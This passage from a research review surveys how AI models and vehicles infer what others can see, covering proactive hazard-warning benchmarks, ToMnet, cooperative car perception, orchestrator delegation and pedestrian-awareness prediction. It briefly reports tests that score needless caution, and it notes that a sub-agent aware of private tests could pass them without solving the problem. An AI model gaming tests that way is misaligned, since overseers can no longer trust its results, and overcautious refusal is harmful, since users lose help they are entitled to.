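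Much of this fits the model simply taking the nearest object that matches the request. Annese and colleagues found that when the model and the director could both see both ties, the model always chose correctly if the intended tie was closer and nearly always chose wrongly if it was farther away. The best plan in both cases was to ask the director which tie they wanted. The model never asked when the intended tie was closer, so it succeeded by luck. Giving it worked examples of good plans from other scenes did not consistently improve its performance.

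The model also succeeded every time when the object was out of its sight and no similar object could be confused with it. In their discussion, Annese and colleagues count this scene among the difficult ones, but their results show no failures there. The experiments were small, with five attempts per scene, and used a model from early 2025. A newer model might well ask more questions.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

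In all of these tests, someone asks the model a question or gives it an instruction. But people who have not noticed a danger will not ask about it, so an assistant has to speak up unprompted to protect them. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PaSBench to test this. The model receives a few pictures or a written log of someone's activities, such as picking wild mushrooms to eat or leaving a heater on, and decides whether to warn them.

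Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, identified the right danger in 71% of its responses to pictures and 64% of its responses to text. It was also inconsistent, failing at least once in 16 attempts on 45% of the picture scenarios and 55% of the text ones. The instructions told the model to act as a reminder assistant, so its warnings were not entirely spontaneous. Every scenario contained a danger, so the test did not penalize models for warning too readily.

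*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added that penalty and also scored the timing of warnings. It used 481 videos leading up to an accident and 259 ordinary ones. In one accident video, an infant starts climbing the rail of a crib about eight seconds before falling. In another, a car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before a collision with a cyclist. On the strictest measure, a model succeeds only if its first warning names the right danger and comes after the danger becomes visible and at least one second before the accident.

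The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 20.0% of the accident videos. It gave some warning early enough in 93.6% of them, but its first warning usually came before there was anything to warn about. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 14.3% and gave false warnings in 46.7% of the ordinary videos. It did much better in homes than on roads. In ordinary driving videos, it gave false warnings in 81.9% of clips and averaged about 39 of them per clip. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models react to activity in general, and normal traffic has a lot of it.

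These results come from models available in May 2026, and newer ones may be better. The models were also too slow to keep up with the video. The test gives them a new stretch every 0.3 seconds, but the fastest model typically took 3.5 seconds to respond. The researchers effectively paused the video while the models worked, so the scores are higher than they would be in live use.

Models do much better in conversation, where there is no time pressure. For *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) wrote 195 conversations in which a user asks for help with an everyday task and shares pictures. In one, the user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to make a cold tomato dish on the same board, without saying whether they have cleaned it. A good reply helps with the dish and addresses the risk of contamination with more than a vague reminder to be careful.

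Claude Opus 5.5 handled the danger properly in 92.7% of conversations, GPT-6 Sol in 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 81.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 55.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the replies, including its own, though people checked a sample of its verdicts. Most of the models did better when written descriptions replaced the pictures, which suggests that they sometimes missed the danger because they missed the relevant detail in an image.

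*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tests for needless caution. Its 2,013 questions with pictures include harmless situations that an overcautious model might treat as dangerous, and its scoring gives credit for clear, informative warnings rather than refusals.

### Warning someone because they do not know

None of these four tests checks whether the model warned because the person was unaware. In PaSBench-Video, a correct warning about a braking car earns the same credit whether or not the driver is already slowing down for it. In DailySafe's cutting-board conversation, the user put the chicken on the board themselves. A model could do well on either test by reacting to the danger alone, without considering what the person knows. SimpleToM and the Director Task concern what someone doesn't know, but nobody in them needs a warning from the model.

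The chimpanzee experiments came closer, because the snake stayed the same while the companions' knowledge varied. A similar test for AI models could use a glass dish on a kitchen counter. The dish is either cold or straight out of the oven but looks the same either way. A flatmate who is about to clear the counter either saw where it came from or was in another room. The model is given all of this information and should warn the flatmate only if the dish is hot and the flatmate was in another room.

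| | Flatmate watched | Flatmate was elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dish is hot | No warning needed | Warn |
| Dish is cold | No warning needed | No warning needed |

A model that warned about every hot dish would be right in three of the four versions without considering the flatmate, so the test should give credit only if the model gets both hot versions right. The danger should also be fairly mild, so that warning someone who already knows about it is an error. If a mistake could kill someone, it makes sense to warn them even if they have almost certainly noticed the danger, as the calculation for the walker and the box showed.

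Following Guo and colleagues, the researchers should not ask the model what the flatmate saw before scoring its warning, or should run the test both with and without that question. If the model gives no warning, they could ask afterwards to find out whether it misjudged what the flatmate knew or judged correctly but failed to act. The warning should also come before the flatmate touches the dish and include the fact the flatmate lacks, that the dish has just come out of the oven.

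A flatmate who is in another room is an easy case. The test is harder if the flatmate is in the kitchen but a cupboard door blocks their view, if they are facing the oven while reading a message, or if someone else has told them the dish is cold. The message case is the hardest to include because a video cannot show for certain what a person noticed. Researchers could film real people and ask them immediately afterwards what they noticed. This would be slower than generating scenes by computer, but the answers would be a better basis for scoring than lines of sight.

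## Simulations of AI agents that model each other's limited view

The agent with the limited view may be a machine. A driverless car cannot see through a building, and an AI program working in a team may know only what its teammates pass on. Researchers mostly study these cases in simulation, where they set each agent's perceptual limits. They can change one limit, keep everything else the same and measure the effect, which is hard to do with people in a street. But a simulation cannot show whether real agents have the limits its designers chose.

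### An observer that learns what others can see

Most calculations that infer what a walker has seen rely on an observation function that a researcher wrote by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tested whether a neural network could learn the equivalent by watching agents. Their observer, ToMnet, has three parts. One summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarises its behaviour so far in the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next.

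The agents it watched were also neural networks, trained to move around small grids containing walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had a favourite object but got the full reward only if it stepped on a star before collecting that object. Each agent could see only the 5-by-5 block of squares centred on itself. One time in ten, the objects swapped places as the agent reached the star. An agent that could see the swap usually changed course, while one that could not carried on towards the place where it had last seen its favourite, much as Max looks for his chocolate in the wrong box.

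ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including swaps that the agent missed, so it had to ignore those swaps to predict the agent correctly. To test this, Rabinowitz and colleagues moved agents past their favourite object to a star either nearby or farther away. A swap within two squares made the agents much less likely to turn back towards the old location, while a swap out of sight made no difference. Given four past episodes of each agent, ToMnet predicted both patterns for agents that were not used in its training.

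In a mixed population, ToMnet also inferred from past behaviour how far each agent could see. It easily distinguished blind agents from those with a 3-by-3 view, but hardly distinguished agents with 7-by-7 views from those with 9-by-9 views, which behaved similarly. Its estimate of where an agent's view ended was also imprecise, and it predicted that some distant swaps would affect agents that could not have seen them.

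ToMnet made much the same predictions when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that it had implicitly learned that agents act on their own, possibly mistaken, picture of the world. It may have learned something simpler, that distant changes don't alter an agent's next step, which would be enough to pass the main test.

They also trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict the reports. This worked, but an observer in the real world rarely has a record of other people's beliefs to learn from. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) explores whether an observer could learn from its own beliefs instead. Rabinowitz and colleagues also left to future work observers whose own view is limited, as any car's or robot's would be.

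### Eating the apple unseen

ToMnet only makes predictions, but in a task from *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023), an agent has to act on what another can see. The agent shares a room with a scripted peer and earns a reward for eating an apple only if the peer does not see it do so. The peer sees a block of squares in front of it, and in a harder version obstacles hide parts of that block. The task is based on a 2001 experiment in which apes took only the food that a dominant male could not see.

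An agent might do fairly well without considering the peer, for example by eating whenever there are obstacles around the apple. Kovač and colleagues therefore trained a control agent under the same rule but without the peer in its observations. The ordinary agent did better than this control, so it must have used the peer's position or gaze. It did worse than a third agent that had the room to itself and earned a reward every time it ate. That gap may overstate the ordinary agent's mistakes, because the agent sometimes has to wait for the peer to look away and each episode ends after 80 steps.

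The task also skips a difficult part of the problem by giving the agent the peer's position and gaze direction as numbers. Vision-language models often fail to read gaze from photographs.

This reward trains the agent to learn where the peer cannot see and take something there, which is hiding rather than protection. To train protection, a designer could put a hazard in the same room and reward the agent for warning the peer only when the hazard is out of the peer's sight. The control would still be useful, because an agent that could not observe the peer would not know when to warn it.

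### Cars that tell each other what they see

Cars can use the same kind of estimate more cooperatively. In an example from *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022), a white car and a red car are about to collide because neither can see the other. A blue car can see the red one and could tell the white car about it. Exchanging such information by radio is called cooperative perception, and roadside sensors can take part too.

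The vehicles share limited radio bandwidth, so they cannot send each other everything they sense. *The Search for Relevance* (2025) points out that, under current standards, cars frequently send data about the objects they have detected regardless of which ones matter to the receivers. A car that could identify what information each receiver lacked could send much less.

Where2comm does this by having the receiver ask. Each vehicle divides its surroundings into a grid and calculates a confidence *C*, between 0 and 1, that each cell contains an object. It then sends the others a request map, *R* = 1 − *C*, which is high wherever it has not confidently detected anything. Vehicle *i* ranks the cells it could describe to vehicle *j* by

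*C*ᵢ × *R*ⱼ = *C*ᵢ × (1 − *C*ⱼ)

and sends its data for the highest-ranked cells until it reaches the bandwidth limit.

Suppose the blue car's confidence is 0.9 for the cell containing the red car, and the white car's is 0.1. That cell scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A lorry that both cars see clearly scores 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A patch of empty road, where each has a confidence of 0.05, scores about 0.05. The blue car therefore sends its data on the red car first. The white car's low confidence could mean that the road is empty or that its view is blocked, and the blue car's confidence distinguishes the two cases.

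This method deals with ignorance but not false belief. If the white car is confident that it sees a vehicle where there is only a shadow, its request for that cell and the blue car's confidence are both low, so the cell's score is close to zero and nobody corrects the mistake. The method also requires the receiver to describe the gaps in its own view, which a pedestrian does not do.

Hu and colleagues tested Where2comm on real recordings from a car and a roadside unit (DAIR-V2X) and on several simulated datasets, including one of cars with cameras (OPV2V). The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections, with the approximate message size in brackets.

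| Data | No sharing | Best earlier method | Where2comm, smaller messages | Where2comm, larger messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X (real) | 50.0 | 56.0 (19 MB) | 58.5 (0.3 MB) | 63.5 (1.5 MB) |
| OPV2V (simulated) | 22.7 | 39.8 (5.1 MB) | 40.1 (51 bytes) | 47.1 (6.9 MB) |

On the real recordings, Where2comm found more objects than the best earlier method while using less than a tenth of the data. In the 51-byte result, much of the rise from 22.7 to 40.1 may come from a better-trained detector rather than from anything the cars sent each other, because 51 bytes hold only about a dozen numbers in the format used. The formula for message size also leaves out the request maps.

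Not all of the saving comes from knowing what the receiver lacks. In the first round of messages, no requests have arrived yet, so each sender picks the cells where it is most confident there is an object. This already worked well because it leaves out empty road. Further rounds, which use the requests, steadily improved the results.

### Sending only the car that matters

Other methods estimate what the receiver knows instead of waiting for a request. A 2019 method by Higuchi and colleagues keeps a running estimate of which messages each neighbouring car has received, and sends an item only if it would noticeably change what that neighbour believes. Others calculate which objects are visible from the neighbour's position. *ITS Fairy* (Wang, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guesswork by having a roadside server read the reports cars already send about what they have detected.

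For each car, the server lists the nearby vehicles that the car has not reported. It checks whether any of them would pass within five metres of the car in the next ten seconds if both kept their speed and direction. If so, it sends that vehicle's position, speed and heading to the car, and the car's own software decides whether to brake. The system therefore performs a simple version of all four steps from perception to protection.

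Wang and colleagues simulated two lanes merging beside a building that blocked the cars' sensors. For each encounter, they recorded the shortest time to the cars' nearest approach that a car's own software calculated. At speeds from 40 to 120 km/h, the median was at most 0.08 seconds without the server's help and between 3.8 and 9.5 seconds with it. At each speed, every encounter with help had a longer time than any without it. A four-way junction gave similar results.

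The cars used the same control software with and without help, so the extra information must have caused the difference. But part of the gap comes from how Wang and colleagues measured it. The software needs data on the other car to calculate a margin, and without help it gets that data only once the other car is in view. A value near zero could mean a crash or a car that stopped just in time, so these figures are not collision rates. The 100 encounters at each speed repeated the same routes. Wang and colleagues also did not compare their method with sending data on every nearby object.

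They also deleted 80% of the server's messages to see when the benefit disappeared. At 120 km/h, the median margin was still 3.6 seconds when the server checked for danger ten times a second. When it checked only once a second, the margin fell to 0.08 seconds, the same as with no help. At that rate, a message gets through about once every five seconds, and the car covers roughly 170 metres in that time.

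### When the partner does not have the assumed limits

All of these systems assume something about what the receiver knows. In *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that send only what is new and relevant to the cars around them. For example, when the receivers are approaching a junction, the sender leaves out information about vehicles driving away from it. In dense traffic, the radio network could support up to 4.1 times as many vehicles.

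Each car decides what is new by assuming that every message it has received also reached all the other intended receivers. This resembles the egocentric bias of many vision-language models. If a lorry blocked the radio signal to one of those receivers, the sender would leave out the information that car had missed. *Resilience of Task-Oriented V2X Networks to Incomplete Information Sharing* (2026) examines such errors by varying how often a sender assumes that others already know what it has received.

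ITS Fairy makes the weaker assumption that a car knows about the objects it has reported. This assumption can still fail if the car reports a cyclist, loses sight of them behind a van and deletes them from its memory, while the server still counts the cyclist as known to the car. All the simulated sensors also have a range of 50 metres, whereas the range of real sensors varies with the weather, dirt on the lens and the object they are detecting. Relay Chain has the same limitation because its fields of view are fixed, and so do the simulated people in the cooking game Overcooked.

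DAIR-V2X contains real sensor recordings with real obstructions, so Where2comm's results on that dataset do not depend on an invented model of what a sensor can detect. But the recordings are fixed, so they cannot show whether a driver or a car would have used the shared information to avoid a collision.

Sharing can also do harm if cars misjudge their own positions, because they then report objects in the wrong places. Hu and colleagues added random errors to the positions of simulated drones. One earlier method became worse than not sharing once the typical error exceeded 0.4 metres, while Where2comm remained better than not sharing at every error level tested, up to 0.6 metres.

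### Language models that direct other models

Developers now often split a large task between several language models. One model, the orchestrator, writes instructions for the others, called sub-agents. This gives it an advantage over a car or a person, because it knows exactly what it has told each sub-agent, but it still has to work out what each one needs.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) tested this with 110 scenarios, each with 2 to 6 roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. One piece is a distractor that no sub-agent needs, such as advice on writing prompts. The model either assigns the pieces to roles or writes the actual instructions. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

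| Model | Needed facts assigned to the right role | Scenarios passed, assigning facts | Scenarios passed, writing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.2% | 55.5% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95.8% | 37.3% | 26.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.6% | 38.6% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.3% | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 20.0% | 23.6% |

The average pass rate for all 33 models was only 17.2%, but the first column is more relevant to whether a sub-agent lacks a fact. Most of the leading models assigned about 95% of the needed facts correctly and failed scenarios because they left out a few facts or included a few extra ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception and left out more than a third of the needed facts. Models often dropped background information that several roles needed, failing to give it to between 12% and 45% of the sub-agents that should have had it, depending on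 the role and the type of team.

Some mistakes clearly show that a model failed to consider the sub-agent's position. For example, a model might put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where the sub-agent can find it only after reading the file.

Telling every sub-agent everything would prevent omissions but cause other problems. For example, if one sub-agent writes a program and another checks it with private tests, the first can use knowledge of those tests to pass them without solving the real problem. The orchestrator therefore has to decide what to withhold from each sub-agent as well as what to tell it.

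Asking models to list each sub-agent's needs before writing the instructions did not raise the pass rate. Sun and colleagues tried this only on three small models that rarely passed, so it might still help stronger ones. They also wrote the answer key, and their automatic scoring of written instructions can give a good paraphrase a low score. They scored the instructions without running the sub-agents, so the results do not show how often an omission would have spoiled the work.

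*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of final answers when models delegated web searches. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy over working without it. It could substantially reduce accuracy when a question depended on events after the orchestrator's training data ended, although the same model did much better when it used the search tools itself. Recurring problems included distorted questions to the sub-agents and information lost between agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) scores orchestrators separately on dividing up a task, delegating it and combining the results, and found that models differ in which of these they do well.

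Unlike the blue car, the outdated orchestrator is the one that lacks information. If a user asks about a minister appointed last month, an orchestrator that remembers only the previous minister might put the old name in its request, causing the sub-agent to search for the wrong person. Including the user's original wording in the request would give the sub-agent a chance to notice the mistake.

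## Pedestrians: predicting who has not noticed the car

A car has to infer from its cameras whether a pedestrian has seen it, usually from the direction of the pedestrian's head. Since at least 2014, researchers have used head direction to help predict whether someone walking towards the kerb will stop or continue into the road. In staged encounters, models that include it make better predictions, mainly about people who have seen the car and are going to stop. There is much less evidence that it identifies people on real streets who have not noticed the car.

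### Adding awareness to the prediction

An error of 30 centimetres in a pedestrian's predicted position can change whether a car treats them as in its path. A program that only tracks movement cannot detect a stop until the pedestrian begins to slow. Some earlier models anticipated such changes by giving the pedestrian goals and a wish to avoid collisions, but they assumed the pedestrian was aware of everything nearby. *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) dropped that assumption.

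Their model uses images from a camera behind the windscreen of an approaching car to predict where the pedestrian will be about one second later. In the model, the pedestrian is either standing still or walking at a steady speed that varies from person to person. The probability of switching between the two depends on three yes-or-no variables, which are whether the situation is risky, whether the pedestrian has seen the car, and whether they are at the kerb.

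The model judges risk by how close the car and the pedestrian would come if both kept their current speed and direction. "At the kerb" means at the distance from the road where people usually stop. For awareness, the model has a simple memory:

*has seen*ₜ = *has seen*ₜ₋₁ or *sees*ₜ

Here *sees*ₜ is true if the pedestrian's head points within 45° of the camera at time *t*. After one look, the model treats the pedestrian as aware of the car from then on, even if they turn away.

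The model updates its probability for each variable after every video frame, much as the observer of the walker and the box does after every step. An image classifier scores how strongly the head seems to point in each of eight directions. If the head is far away or in shadow, all the scores are low and barely change the probabilities. The model also uses movement as evidence of awareness. If a pedestrian in danger nears the kerb without slowing, the model lowers the probability that they have seen the car.

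In one recording, a man walks towards the kerb while the car approaches on a collision course. He has not looked at the car 1.25 seconds before his last step, and the model predicts that he will keep walking. About 0.7 seconds later, he has turned his head and seen it. The model now gives a high probability to both risk and awareness, but because he has not yet reached the kerb, it predicts that he will walk to the kerb and stop, which he does. A version without the kerb variable predicts his stopping point less accurately. A version without the risk, awareness and kerb variables confidently predicts the wrong position, because its prediction changes only after his movement does.

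### What head direction added

Kooij and colleagues tested the model on 58 recordings of four men at eight locations. They told the drivers and pedestrians what to do, and the car had the right of way. The table covers the recordings in which the car and pedestrian were on a collision course. It converts the published scores into ratios that compare the probability each version of the model gave to the pedestrian's actual position one second later with the probability from a version that used none of the three variables.

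| Variables used | Has seen the car, stops | Has not seen it, crosses | Has seen it, crosses anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Awareness | 1.14 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Risk | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Awareness and risk | 1.75 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Awareness, risk and kerb | 2.53 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The full model was much better at predicting the men who stopped, but the kerb variable accounted for a large part of the gain. Kooij and colleagues did not test a model with risk and kerb but without awareness, so their results don't show how much head direction contributed.

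The middle column matters more for protection. Using risk alone made predictions worse for men who had not seen the car, because it raised the predicted probability that someone in danger would stop. Adding head direction corrected most of this error, but the full model still did slightly worse on these men than the version with no variables, which tends to predict that people will keep walking. The full model's main practical benefit would therefore be fewer false alarms about people who are about to stop.

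Even that benefit may not require a model of awareness. Kooij and colleagues compared their model with an older, slower method that matches a pedestrian's position and visible body movement to a library of recordings. The older method was slightly better at predicting the men who stopped, but slightly worse at predicting those who crossed without having seen the car.

The last column shows a more serious weakness. The model was trained on recordings in which everyone who saw a dangerous car stopped, so it did badly when a man saw the car and crossed anyway. Replacing the classifier's scores with hand-labelled head directions made this worse, cutting the probability the model gave to the man's actual position to about a sixteenth. Kooij and colleagues point out that a car could use such a poor fit to detect unusual behaviour and switch to a simpler model. That is sensible, but the poor fit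 would appear only after the pedestrian had failed to slow down.

Looking at a car and then crossing in front of it is also fairly normal. In their review *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) note that pedestrians often make eye contact with a driver before crossing, to make sure the driver has seen them and will slow down. At a crossing where the driver is expected to give way, a pedestrian who looks at the car may therefore be about to cross. Kooij and colleagues suggest adding a variable for who has the right of way.

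### Adding the driver's awareness

Later models reused the same structure. According to the survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), Kooij and colleagues extended their model in 2019 to cyclists who may turn, and a model by Blaiotta combined an awareness variable with forces that push simulated pedestrians away from obstacles. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) explains that the useful clue for the cyclists was an arm signal.

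Roth and colleagues also modeled the driver. Their model treats the driver as having seen the pedestrian if the driver's head has pointed within 10° of the pedestrian, or the driver's eyes within 4°. It also includes the car's distance from the pedestrian's crossing point, since drivers tend to brake at certain distances. It then predicts the paths of the car and the pedestrian and calculates the probability that they will overlap.

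The team staged 93 encounters on two empty public roads, with four trained drivers, four pedestrians and a target speed of 20 km/h. They told some pedestrians to watch the car and others to keep facing forward, and gave the drivers similar instructions. The encounters covered nine combinations of danger, awareness and behaviour. In two of these combinations, the car would have hit the pedestrian if the driver had not stopped. The researchers replaced the end of those recordings with a car that kept going.

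In their main tests, Roth and colleagues made predictions 1.5 seconds ahead, in which time a car at 20 km/h travels about 8 metres. They would have preferred 2.5 seconds, enough for a driver to feel no danger, but found even 1.5 seconds difficult.

In one encounter, the pedestrian had not noticed the car, but the driver had seen the pedestrian and was going to brake. A model that assumed constant speeds estimated the risk of collision at 66%, and one that allowed for braking and stopping but ignored context estimated it at 56%. The full model's estimate stayed below 10%, but it rose above 18% in another encounter, where neither person was aware of the other. With a warning threshold between 10% and 18%, the full model would therefore have triggered a warning only in the second encounter. No threshold would have achieved this with either of the simpler models.

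Roth and colleagues set each model's threshold to give false alarms 1% of the time across the whole dataset. At 1.5 seconds, the earlier pedestrian model detected 18% of the moments of collision, and the version that also used the driver's gaze detected 27%. This gain is useful, but its size is uncertain because the collisions came from at most 40 staged encounters.

In several other comparisons, the extra information made little or no difference:

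- Up to about 1.3 seconds ahead, the models that used context detected collisions about equally well, whether or not they included the driver. Up to 0.75 seconds, all of them detected nearly every one.
- Measuring the driver's eyes worked no better than measuring the driver's head, even though it gave more confidence that an attentive driver had seen the pedestrian.
- Information about the driver did not improve predictions of the pedestrian's path. It did not improve predictions of the car's path either, once the model included where drivers usually brake.
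- When nobody changed speed, the constant-speed model had the smallest average error, at 65 cm for pedestrians and 52 cm for cars.

Roth and colleagues attribute the small difference between eyes and head to the memory variable, because a driver who glances at the pedestrian once counts as aware either way. They also note that the model has no direct link from the pedestrian's awareness to the driver's braking, so it does not represent what the driver believes the pedestrian knows. In their encounters, a driver who had seen the pedestrian braked if the pedestrian was unaware but drove on if the pedestrian was watching the car.

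The tests also never removed the pedestrian's head direction while keeping the other information, so they show that context helps, but not how much of the help comes from knowing whether the pedestrian looked.

### Measuring eyes and small heads

Cameras on cars can rarely track a pedestrian's gaze precisely, so Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) used virtual reality to test how much gaze data would improve predictions of a pedestrian's path. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, 51 people walked across a simulated shopping street while automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h. The researchers trained a neural network to predict two seconds of movement from the previous two. They then added different kinds of information and measured how far the final predicted position was from the real one.

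| Information added | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.90 cm | |
| Whether the person is looking at a shuttle | 24.12 cm | +0.9% |
| Head direction (best version) | 23.19 cm | −3.0% |
| Eye direction (best version) | 22.95 cm | −4.0% |
| The situation | 22.66 cm | −5.2% |
| Eye direction and the situation | 21.88 cm | −8.5% |

"The situation" means the shuttle's angle of approach, whether it gives way, whether it displays a signal, and how many shuttles there are. Eye direction helped most when the shuttle came from behind the person's shoulder, where it reduced the error by 5.4%, compared with 3.1% for head direction. People have to turn their eyes and head a long way to see a shuttle coming from there. Overall, eye direction reduced the error by only about a quarter of a centimetre more than head direction did, and this difference was not clearly significant after correcting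 for the number of comparisons.

Of these, whether the person was looking at a shuttle is closest to the awareness variable, but it did not help at all. Li and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no label loses useful detail about eye movement, and that people also monitor traffic with their peripheral vision. Another likely reason is that almost everyone in the experiment was aware of the shuttles. Every trial included one, and participants watched the shuttles for more than four seconds on average before crossing. Eye direction may have helped because people tend to look where they are about to turn, rather than because it showed what they knew.

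On a real street, even the head may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Pedestrian Head-Orientation Recognition Network for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction*, trained a small neural network to identify which of eight directions a head faces in such images. It was right 97.35% of the time on test images from the same collections as its training data, which include images of an airport terminal and of people on a coffee break. A standard, larger network scored 97.23%.

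Most of the mistakes were between neighbouring directions. These can still matter because each direction covers 45°, so "front right" includes heads on both sides of the 45° limit that Kooij and colleagues used to decide whether someone sees the car. Occasional errors could also build up in the memory variable. Suppose a system marked a person as aware after a single frame that showed a look, and 1% of frames wrongly showed one. If the errors were independent, then after three seconds at 16 frames per second the system would have marked as aware 38% of the people who never looked. The model by Kooij and colleagues reduces this problem by weighing the strength of the evidence and linking each frame to the one before.

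Many learned predictors use video and movement to predict directly whether a pedestrian will cross, without estimating whether the pedestrian has noticed the car. Researchers usually test them on two datasets of real street recordings, JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation). *TrajFusionNet* (2025), which presents one such predictor, describes JAAD as 346 clips of pedestrians before crossing events, with labels for their actions. PIE has almost ten times as many frames, all recorded in Toronto in clear weather.

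It is unclear how much these predictors gain from knowing where a pedestrian looked. Li, Huang and colleagues ran their network on JAAD and PIE, but they give only example images and do not test whether its output improves crossing predictions. Overall scores could also hide a gain, because the full version of JAAD adds 2,100 pedestrians who are away from the road and not crossing, and a predictor can probably classify most of them from position alone. A better test would compare the same predictor with and without the looking labels, using only people near the kerb with a car approaching.

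### When head direction misleads

People can know about a car without facing it, because they may hear it or notice movement at the edge of their vision, which extends well beyond 45° to each side. Kooij and colleagues assumed the 45° limit and said that studies of people could provide a better one, while Roth and colleagues used 30°. Treating an unaware pedestrian as aware is the more dangerous mistake, and relying on head direction can lead to it in several ways.

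A pedestrian can face the road while paying attention to a phone. In *When Vehicles See Pedestrians with Phones*, Rangesh and Trivedi (2018) trained a system to tell from pose, hands and gaze whether a pedestrian was texting, holding a phone to their ear or doing neither. They cite Thompson and colleagues, who found that 29.8% of pedestrians did something distracting while crossing, and that texting was the riskiest of the technological and social distractions. Byington and colleagues found that distracted people in a simulated street looked left and right less often and were more likely to be hit or nearly hit. They also waited longer and were slower to start when there was a safe gap. A phone is therefore a good reason for a car to be cautious, but it does not reliably show that the person is about to step out.

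A pedestrian may also look at the car, notice it and misjudge its approach. For a car of width *w* and speed *v* that will arrive in time *T*, the earlier formula for how fast an approaching car appears to grow becomes

*w*/(*vT*²)

Five seconds before reaching a pedestrian, a car at 60 km/h appears to grow half as fast as one at 30 km/h. Faster cars therefore give a weaker visual warning for the same time to react, and children are generally worse than adults at judging the approach of fast cars. A child may look at a speeding car and still step out. A model that predicts that the child will stop because the child looked could make its most confident error in this case, and better head detection would increase its confidence.

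A blind pedestrian's head direction is largely unrelated to whether they have noticed a car. They may face a car without being aware of it, or turn an ear towards the traffic and hear the car while appearing to look elsewhere. *Text to Blind Motion* (Kim, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) notes that many blind people do not face forward before stepping into the road. They may also veer from a straight line, explore the kerb with a cane, or step into the road unexpectedly because of an obstacle such as a parked truck.

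Kim and colleagues fitted motion sensors to ten blind people, one person with low vision, and their canes or guide dogs. The participants walked eight urban routes, producing the BlindWays dataset of 1,029 motion clips with written descriptions. Existing models that generate human movement from a description did poorly on the dataset because they were trained on sighted people. That is a reason to doubt other predictors trained only on sighted people, although Kim and colleagues did not test a car's prediction system. The dataset also does not record whether the participants knew about a particular car.

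A car could make some of these errors less likely by recognising a white cane or guide dog and then ignoring head direction. It would still have to allow for people whose disability is not visible.

### Recordings without a measure of awareness

None of these datasets directly measures whether a pedestrian had noticed the car. Kooij and colleagues labelled pedestrians as seeing the car when their heads pointed towards it, so their results cannot test whether head direction reveals awareness. The "unaware" pedestrians in the encounters staged by Roth and colleagues knew from the experiment that a car was coming and had agreed not to look. Someone who is really unaware might walk differently, or notice the car late and jump back.

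Natural recordings avoid the acting but contain few dangerous moments. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, searched 33,648 driving logs from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and found three cases in which a vehicle emerged from a hidden position into the path of a simulated car following the recorded route. Recordings also do not show why a person stopped. A pedestrian who pauses at the kerb may have seen the car or may be waiting for a friend.

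Kooij and colleagues mention an experiment by Hamaoka and colleagues (2013) that measured awareness more directly. Pedestrians wore sensors that recorded head turns, and they pressed a button when they recognised an approaching vehicle. Comparing the button presses with the head turns would show how often a look leads to recognition. But having to press a button probably makes people more watchful than usual, and the method could not safely be used with people about to step in front of a real car.

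### What the car cannot see and what the pedestrian cannot see

A car can also be unable to see the pedestrian, and research on occlusion-aware planning mostly concerns this problem. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner that tracks everywhere a hidden road user could be. It looks for an efficient route assuming nobody will emerge, but keeps a safe fallback in case somebody does. The planner guarantees that the car will avoid hidden road users who follow the traffic rules, but this guarantee may not cover a pedestrian who steps out because they have not noticed the car.

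Ma and colleagues created tests for such planners by adding hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to real driving logs and controlling when they become visible. When cyclists appeared longer before a possible impact, one planner's collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. A second planner did worse with more time. Training it on examples of safe responses cut its collision rate by 54.8 percentage points in tests where the car could still avoid the hazard after it appeared, but also made it cover less distance when there was no hazard.

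These tests define visibility by tracing lines from a sensor 2.3 metres above the ground on the car. They do not consider whether the hidden person can see the car. This often makes little difference, because a parked lorry that hides a child from the car usually hides the car from the child too, and the car should slow down for either reason. But the two problems call for different actions when the car can see something the pedestrian cannot.

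Suppose a tall automated van, two metres wide, stops in the lane nearest the kerb to let a pedestrian cross. A car is approaching from behind at 50 km/h in a second lane going the same direction. The van's sensors detect both the pedestrian and the car, so a planner that accounts only for what the van cannot see has no important hidden object to consider. The van is also safe while it stands still, so this planner can stop it two metres from the pedestrian's path and wait.

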